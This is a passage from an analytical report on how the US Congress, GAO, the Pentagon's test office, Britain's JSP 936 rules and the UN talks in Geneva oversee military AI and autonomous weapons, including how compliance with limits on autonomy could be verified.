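The act for fiscal 2026 added a faster notice for waivers. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The duration is useful because the directive sets no expiry date for waivers. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual lists, so the committees should learn of any weapon that had its legal review waived, is still under legal review or failed it. The directive's waiver clause covers only senior review, so any waiver of a legal review would deserve immediate questions.

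Crews at the airfield described earlier would launch about 130 interceptors in the 30 days before the notice was due, at the assumed rate of 400 launches in three months. Congress has set much shorter deadlines elsewhere. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, gives a president 48 hours to report sending forces into hostilities.

LawAI lists other AI provisions in the 2026 act, including a framework for assessing AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI.

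### The fiscal 2027 bills

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft act that would write much more of the policy on autonomous weapons into law. The text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Liang reports that the act would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

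Putting the review into law would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. The record of near misses would also be valuable, because every copy of a trained seeker has the same faults.

The requirement for supervision is harder to assess because its effect depends on how lawyers read it. No one supervises an interceptor that homes on its target after jamming cuts its radio link, so a strict reading could rule out weapons that senior officials may now approve. If lawyers accept a limit on time and area as supervision, the provision would add little to the directive.

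The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. Another bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that now need no senior review because an operator picks the target. The House committee's version of the defence act would require the Pentagon to update its directive, considering many of the same issues, but would leave the department more freedom over the content.

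The two chambers had apparently not agreed on a final act by early December 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the prospects for the act and the defence spending bills were both uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the two together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the act doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it lapses and members have to start again.

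That might help its supporters, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee. But by 12 November they had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

Congress also exercises control through yearly spending bills, which let it attach conditions to the money and refuse the next instalment. The administration instead asked for much of its 2027 money for new weapons through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a large package by simple majority. Figures in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* put about 98% of the Golden Dome request in that package. The Pentagon argues that this gives it flexibility for large, one-time investments, while House appropriators call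 the approach "risky and uncoordinated". It also gives Congress fewer occasions to ask whether last year's tests worked. The Senate's draft spending bill would move $9.4 billion for Golden Dome back into the yearly process.

### GAO's study of October 2026

A Senate committee asked GAO to examine "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. GAO published the study, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026.

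The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. A May 2021 memo added six tenets on governance, operators' trust, development, requirements, cooperation with partners and the workforce. A 2022 plan turned these into 64 actions and assigned them to offices across the department. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 were incomplete as of April 2026. The 35 finished actions may not be the important ones. Officials say one of the first was for each component (a service or defence agency) to name or hire someone to lead the work, which is much easier than building a tool that tests a model.

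The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, leads this work through a Responsible AI Division. The division had permission in 2023 to fill ten posts but had filled three by February 2026. By then the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each filled post. A full division still could not have examined every project, but it could have supplied more of the training and tools that project teams told GAO they needed.

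A council that lets components share solutions stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, four components had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter that sets members' duties or how often they meet, so GAO warns that it could lapse again. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" at the Pentagon.

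GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the study, names the five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The answers were mixed:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has the component begun to set up an oversight body? | 9 of 10 yes |
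| Has it begun to set up oversight activities? | 7 of 10 yes |
| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the project's requirements align with the tenets? | 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the output after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |

The four teams that reported finding no risks in use should probably worry an assessor more than the six that reported some, because every weapon has some. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain why four teams had found none.

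Accounts of the four poor answers on requirements differ. KJZZ reports that the projects' requirements weren't "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that no requirement matched them. The first wording could suggest a conflict with the tenets and the second only an omission. An omission is still serious, because testers check a weapon against its requirements. If no requirement covers monitoring, for example, a project can meet its specification without being monitored.

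Bot Mutiny's summary includes two complaints about practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models, a problem GAO also found in its work on AI purchases.

### What a survey of ten can't show

Ten projects are fewer than 3% of those the Pentagon had counted, and CDAO officials thought the true total was probably higher. GAO didn't choose the ten at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. One answer from the Army also isn't evidence about the Army's other projects.

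The survey relied on officials' answers and did not test any weapon. A team that promises monitoring may later lose the money for it. Officials answered between June and August 2025, and the council was not meeting for almost all of that time. Although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, most of the evidence predates the January 2026 strategy to make the whole department "AI first". Conditions could have improved since then because the council is meeting again, or worsened because teams are under more pressure to work quickly.

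But a small sample can disprove a general claim. If an official says every Pentagon AI project has a monitoring plan, three teams that don't know of one would cast serious doubt on the claim.

### The Pentagon's response

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, though eight days was hardly enough time. CDAO officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation, so the agreement on staffing may have little effect.

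The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) counts a recommendation as "resolved" when managers agree to act or propose a suitable remedy, and as "closed" only after inspectors have verified the action. Both of GAO's new recommendations are still open, as are two older ones described in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The older ones are to define which organisations do what when they work together on AI, and to give somebody a deadline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found the Pentagon could not fully do. GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out both of these.

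Hegseth has argued against spending time on such steps, saying in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That can be true of a particular weapon, as the airfield example showed, but someone first has to estimate both risks. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. He has a good point, since most of what the tenets require is ordinary engineering.

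In August 2025 the Pentagon made the CDAO report to the head of research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that this lets the office move much more quickly, which is probably true. But the CDAO also issues guidance on testing AI, and it now answers to an official whose main job is to develop new technology, so a dispute between the two is less likely to reach the deputy secretary.

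### The independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director is a civilian, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who reports directly to the Defense Secretary and to Congress. The director approves operational test plans and, before a major weapon can enter full production, must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The director cannot veto production, so the secretary may still buy a weapon that did badly, but Congress will have the report.

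The law also entitles the director to any Pentagon records the office needs. That right has not been enough in practice, as the missing Army data on Patriot shows.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. According to the order, an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The argument about duplication had some merit, because the services run their own operational tests and DOT&E mostly checks them.

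Reed called the cuts reckless and said they could leave the office unable to oversee important programmes. Some critics also noted that the cuts came soon after the office decided to oversee Golden Dome's tests, though efficiency was the only reason given in the order. The stronger objection is that the office may lose the expertise it needs to check test plans. For a trained seeker, for example, someone has to ask whether the test footage is independent of the training footage. If nobody who knows to ask that is left, the director can still sign the plan, and the signature won't show that the check was missed.

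The office has kept publishing since the cuts, and it criticised missile-defence testing in detail in its fiscal 2025 report. However, that fiscal year began in October 2024, and the office had its full staff for nearly eight months of it. The fiscal 2026 report would be the first to cover a whole year after the cuts. Readers could compare how many programmes it assesses, how often testers attended in person, and in how many entries DOT&E says it lacked the data to reach a conclusion.

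DOT&E may have more work and less money next year. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft act would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries".

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The team planning it is called Project Agincourt. Its chief executive, Owen West, is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and he reports directly to Hegseth. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November set these deadlines:

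- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's powers, including the power to buy weapons.
- 7 January 2027: send President Trump a choice of commander.
- 1 October 2027: begin operating.

The command is meant to have "service-like authorities". The services now buy most drones and their own agencies test them, while DOT&E checks the larger programmes. Under the new plan, companies would presumably still develop the drones, while the command would set requirements, buy many of the drones and prepare forces to use them. Special Operations Command already buys some of its own equipment, so the idea has a precedent. The arrangement could work well, because a buyer who hears from operators every week can fix a bad drone sooner.

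None of the milestones Vincent reports is about testing. The approved mission mentions building drones rapidly, keeping costs down and adapting, but not checking that the drones work.

A Senate proposal would reportedly give such a command its own operational test authority. The services already have test agencies, but those are separate from the offices that buy weapons, and they answer to the heads of organisations large enough to withstand the failure of one drone. The new commander would have one kind of product and one public deadline. If two of ten interceptors missed in August 2027, a tester whose next promotion depends on the commander would have to decide whether the misses count, and so, in effect, whether the command meets its October deadline.

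Supporters could reply that DOT&E is now too small to follow software that changes every few weeks, and that a slow independent test may be out of date before it ends. Those are reasons to let the command run the tests, but not to let it judge the results alone. DOT&E could approve the plans, receive the raw data at the same time as the commander, and send its own conclusions to Congress. DOT&E would need more than 46 people to do this properly.

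Outside interests are also close to the planning. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, on the same day as the command. Musk's SpaceX and Anduril, which Luckey founded, both sell to the Pentagon.

Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The memo still says that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could probably give the planners much of what they want this way, such as permission to buy under existing rules, but he could not reassign duties that the law gives to DOT&E.

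Congress will have one early chance to intervene, because the Senate must confirm the command's four-star commander. The candidate's name is due to reach Trump four days after Democrats take control of the committees. Senators could refuse to vote until the nominee explains who will test the command's weapons and who will see the results.

### Which gaps matter most

All these overseers could miss the low-sun fault in the hypothetical seeker without anyone breaking a rule. The service classifies the interceptor as semi-autonomous, so it appears on none of the lists sent to Congress. GAO surveys that service but asks about another project. The interceptor costs too little to count as a major programme, and DOT&E, short of staff, doesn't use its power to designate it as one.

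Cleared committee staff, GAO and DOT&E can read secret files, so classification would not be the main problem in that case. Secrecy does keep test results from the public and most researchers, and its worst effect may be that outside experts can't help these overseers find mistakes. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by publishing simple counts, such as how many weapons each service has judged exempt from senior review.

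Non-binding guidance is more harmful, because an auditor who finds that a project ignored a memo can only report it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, told NPR that the tenets are only a memo, "not a department instruction". Congress could make the important parts binding with a single law. It would have to choose carefully, because a law that required "appropriate" monitoring would be almost as easy to satisfy as the memo.

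The harm from late reports depends on how fast a weapon changes. A yearly list is adequate for a ship's gun that stays the same for a decade. If engineers retrain a seeker every three weeks, it will go through about 17 versions between lists. Reporting waivers and serious errors within a few days would help more than a longer annual report.

The shortage of technical staff is probably the most serious gap, because every other remedy depends on people who can interpret the evidence. A central record of near misses is of little use if nobody can tell whether a dirty lens or a fault in the model caused them. Congress can require a report within a year, but skilled testers take longer to find and train, and many could earn far more at the companies whose products they would check.

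## How other governments and international bodies oversee military AI

An ally that buys an American interceptor still has to decide whether the Pentagon's evidence is good enough for its own forces. Britain publishes some of the most detailed rules for making that decision. Most governments publish far less. More than a decade of talks has not produced a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

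### What Britain requires of a project

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They apply as soon as a project team considers using AI, and they cover decision-support software and language models as well as weapons. A British program that ranks targets must therefore follow them, while a similar American program may fall outside Directive 3000.09. This wider coverage matters for the planned Digital Targeting Web, which RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes as connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the British forces.

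The team behind the hypothetical interceptor drone would have to:

- take legal advice at the start and identify everyone the weapon could affect, including civilians and the people it targets;
- define the operating envelope and show that the seeker behaves safely outside it;
- set performance targets and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the harm a failure would do;
- keep separate data for training, for testing and for a separate team's verification;
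- state where people exercise control in each agreed use, and who is accountable;
- monitor the weapon and its surroundings in service, and withdraw it if it behaves unacceptably.

After retraining a model, the team must test old behaviour as well as new. Such testing would have shown that the jet-drone update made the model worse on propeller drones. But JSP 936 does not set a pass mark, so the project would still have to decide how large a drop in performance was acceptable.

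These rules add to Britain's existing weapons safety rules. Defence Standard 00-056 covers the safety of a whole system and 00-055 the safety of its software. Under JSP 936, the project team must add any hazards that AI introduces, such as faulty training data, to the weapon's safety case. If AI can't be assured without too much risk, the project must not use it.

A team may also reasonably argue that an AI for planning a lorry's route is no riskier than the person or equipment it replaces. The argument is weaker for a seeker, which could match human gunners' average error rate and still make all its mistakes in low sun, at every base that uses it.

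The rules are also less strict in practice than the word "must" suggests. The cover note calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A project that can't comply has to assess the extra risk and plan how it will comply later.

### Who is accountable in Britain

A project's ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, determines who must approve it:

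| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Each major organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its projects are properly assured. UK Defence Journal reports that all have now done so. Every year, each organisation's board must send the second permanent under secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

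Weapons receive "special attention" under the rules, but they are referred to the ministry's most senior officials only if their risk rating is high enough. The rating should reflect residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If a project team assumes that operators will stop nine out of ten mistaken attacks but they stop only half, five times as many will get through as the team assumed. A team that overestimates its operators may therefore rate its project too low for referral to the senior officials most likely to question that estimate.

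Outsiders can't check the ratings because the method is in the second part of JSP 936, which is unavailable to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool created with the ministry's research laboratory. The ministry does publish a yearly account of the senior officers' work, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026 gives suppliers an important indication of how the ministry expects them to design and assure AI.

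Like the US directive, JSP 936 is policy rather than law, though it binds the ministry's staff. The officials who approve projects also work for the government that wants the weapons. Money is another constraint. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free", since training and technical assurance need funding.

### What Parliament recommended

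In December 2023 the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution*. The committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command and control. It also wanted Parliament to have enough information to scrutinise such weapons.

The UK government declined to adopt a definition of an autonomous weapon, and JSP 936 does not contain one, though it describes autonomous systems in general terms. This makes oversight harder, because Parliament could not easily demand a list like the one Congress receives without agreement on which weapons belong on it.

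A Lords committee can question ministers and publish recommendations, but it cannot block a weapon. Under JSP 936, assurance reaches Parliament through ministers. The policy creates no office like the US DOT&E, which reports directly to Congress.

### The reports that Britain may let AI choose targets

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported on 1 June that British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

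The British defence ministry's published policy does not require a person to pick each target. Its standing position, as Computer Weekly quotes it, calls for "human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". JSP 936 adds that this involvement must suit the context and achieve meaningful human control. Britain already operates Phalanx, which can engage targets automatically.

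The fullest account of the interview, in the Greek outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos, identifies the main speaker as Al Carns, then armed forces minister. He said that there had to be a way to remove the human when necessary, that this did not contradict government policy, and that Britain would keep strict rules. Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* contrasts his remarks with a recent British statement to a UN body that the country has no autonomous weapons operating outside human oversight and no plans to develop any.

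All of these statements can be true if "oversight" includes limits that a commander sets before launch. The reports therefore show that a minister wanted to use the flexibility the policy already allows, not that Britain had dropped a rule. No revised policy seems to have followed. The campaign group Drone Wars UK objects to this flexibility, and told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims are "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

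*The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, quickly signed military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States. It calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Testing is already compulsory under a policy, JSP 936, so the stronger reform would be for Parliament to put it into law.

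### One interceptor under two procedures

Suppose both countries want the same interceptor drone, with the same seeker and homing software. It can either chase one radar track that an operator has chosen or patrol an area and choose its own targets.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the level of approval | Mainly who selects the target | How likely and how serious the harm is |
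| Version that chases one chosen track | Probably no senior review | A risk rating, as for any AI weapon |
| Version that patrols a front line | Three senior officials approve it before development and again before fielding | The same process, perhaps with a higher rating |
| Retrained seeker | New senior review if it differs substantially from an approved one | Tests of old and new behaviour, and a new risk assessment if the risk may have changed |
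| Report to the legislature | Yearly lists of weapons that needed senior review | No list required by JSP 936 |

Both countries also require testing and a legal review, whichever version they buy.

The US procedure sends the patrolling version to senior officials and exempts the single-track version, while the British procedure could do the reverse. On the cautious estimate used earlier, the seeker mistakes up to 6 light aircraft in 1,000 for drones. Beside a flying club, where a light aircraft is in view in one launch out of five, the single-track version could attack up to 12 light aircraft per 10,000 launches. The patrolling version would attack almost none above a front line with no civil traffic.

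For light aircraft, the British approach matches the danger more closely. But outsiders can check the American category more easily, because anyone who knows how operators use the weapon can determine it, whereas the British rating depends on the project's unpublished estimates. A better approach would combine the two by sending senior officials every weapon that selects its own targets, along with any other weapon whose estimated risk is high.

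If Britain bought the finished interceptor from the United States, the Responsible AI Senior Officer would have to be satisfied that it met British policy, even if the Americans had already approved it. That probably means asking the manufacturer for training and test data. Britain may not have much bargaining power. Cole and Wilkinson describe worries in Westminster about "kill switches" and about depending on an ally that some policymakers don't trust.

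### NATO, Israel, Ukraine, China and the European Union

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (the ability to detect and stop unintended behaviour) and bias reduction. The principles are public but only a political commitment, and each member checks its own weapons. A NATO review board is also developing a certification standard. In early 2023 NATO hoped to finish it that year, but JSP 936 still described it as in development in November 2024, and no finished version seems to be public. A shared certificate would save allies from repeating tests, provided it listed the test conditions.

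Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it, though the general law of war does. According to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military said publicly in June 2024 that analysts must independently investigate the targets its software suggests and that an authorised officer must approve any target. The military largely checks its own compliance. It would help outsiders to know how often analysts reject a suggestion and how long they spend on each one.

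Ukraine is a party to the protocol, so it has to review new weapons even during a war. It fields them unusually fast. Units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on new drones, which helps to steer production and quickly shows manufacturers which products work. However, because the scheme rewards hits, it gives nobody much reason to report a mistaken one. British developers now have access to battlefield data from Ukraine through its Avengers AI Labs. JSP 936 requires them to document where training data came from, and they should also find out who confirmed the labels.

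China is also bound by Article 36, but it publishes little about how it tests or reviews weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features: they are lethal, involve no human at any point in a task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If only weapons with all five features were banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. Adding a stop command would then exempt the patrolling interceptor, even if jamming made the command useless.

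The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not cover a drone classifier that only an army uses, though it could apply if an airport bought the same classifier to protect its runway. European armies therefore rely on national rules and the law of war. Some of their suppliers will have to produce evidence for civilian customers, and the armies could request that evidence too.

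### The talks in Geneva

International negotiations take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems worked on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The December draft of its *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The drafts would have prohibited weapons that forces cannot use lawfully and restricted others, for example by limiting their targets and their area and time of operation.

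The experts agreed on a final text overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing the last four is the most serious cut for assurance, because testers can measure reliability and investigators can follow a traceable decision, while "control and judgment" is harder to check.

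Support for a treaty still grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate from the draft in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention. Those 70 are more than half of the parties, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

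In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Reports of the November review conference disagree on whether his target was a finished treaty (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026) or the start of negotiations by the end of the year (LB.ua), but states achieved neither.

The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one.

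The parties instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The new task goes further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But any state that opposed a treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

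Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Anews reports that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. A treaty made this way could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, which probably would not include the largest military powers. States can also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did when they withdrew from the mine treaty because of Russia.

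### Where missile defence fits

Neither side is seriously trying to ban automatic missile defences. POST, the British Parliament's science research office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defence systems, so few countries would join a treaty that banned them.

States and groups that want a treaty mostly want it to prohibit weapons other than defensive systems such as a ship's gun that fires only at missiles. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The ship's gun would probably remain legal under this proposal and the Red Cross's similar one, provided its users could supervise it effectively in the few seconds available.

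States that rely on existing law argue that it already forbids indiscriminate weapons and that any further rules should be national. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. Russia has argued in past sessions that existing highly automated systems need no special restrictions. Turkey's delegate insists in a United Nations transcript that the final text's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

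Turkey's point about constant control is sound for missile defence, where requiring it would mean fewer interceptions. It is a weaker argument against having any treaty, since a treaty could allow supervised missile defence and still ban weapons that find and attack people. Cole and Wilkinson cite a New York Times report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

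### Could anyone verify a limit on autonomy?

Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure uranium, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person or software selects its targets. If a treaty required an operator to approve each target, a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't could have identical airframes, cameras and processors, and differ only in their software.

Inspectors could check whether the digital fingerprint of a drone's software matches that of an approved version. If 5% of a large stockpile carried the forbidden version, checking 59 drones at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a soldier could load the forbidden version after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the approved version waits for human approval, and few governments would let a rival study a weapon's code closely enough to do that.

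Evidence from combat is harder to control. If jamming cuts every link to a drone and the drone then attacks a vehicle that arrived after the jamming began, no operator can have selected that vehicle. Examining captured drones can show what their software was able to do, but not always which mode the operator had chosen.

Investigators can also compare the number of strikes with the number of operators to judge whether people could have checked every target. Suppose 200 drones hit separate targets within a minute and the attacker has ten operators. If a proper check takes 12 seconds, the operators could have made only 50 checks in that minute. The attacker could reply that its operators approved the other 150 targets before launch, so investigators would need to know whether those targets were already visible then.

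Governments could also keep attack logs that they cannot change later without detection. After each attack, an armed force would send a digital fingerprint of the log to a neutral body while keeping the log itself secret. If investigators later requested the log, an altered version would not match the fingerprint. The check would not detect a log that was false from the start or that the force never registered. An obligation to keep such records would also need the concept of traceability, which the experts removed from their text.

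Rules about payloads, locations and types of target would be easier to check than a rule requiring human approval. Satellites can show where a large launcher is, and wreckage can show whether a drone carried a warhead designed to kill people. However, software still determines what a drone with an ordinary warhead will attack.

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can reasonably argue that unverifiable rules mainly restrain states that would behave well anyway. The existing law they prefer has the same weakness, because no inspector checks whether a commander weighed civilian harm before an attack. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but it still gives military lawyers a clear reason to reject such a weapon. However, armies need drones that keep working under jamming far more than they have needed blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people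 might still hold among states that see little advantage in them, but a government that expected its enemy to cheat would probably keep the forbidden software ready to load.
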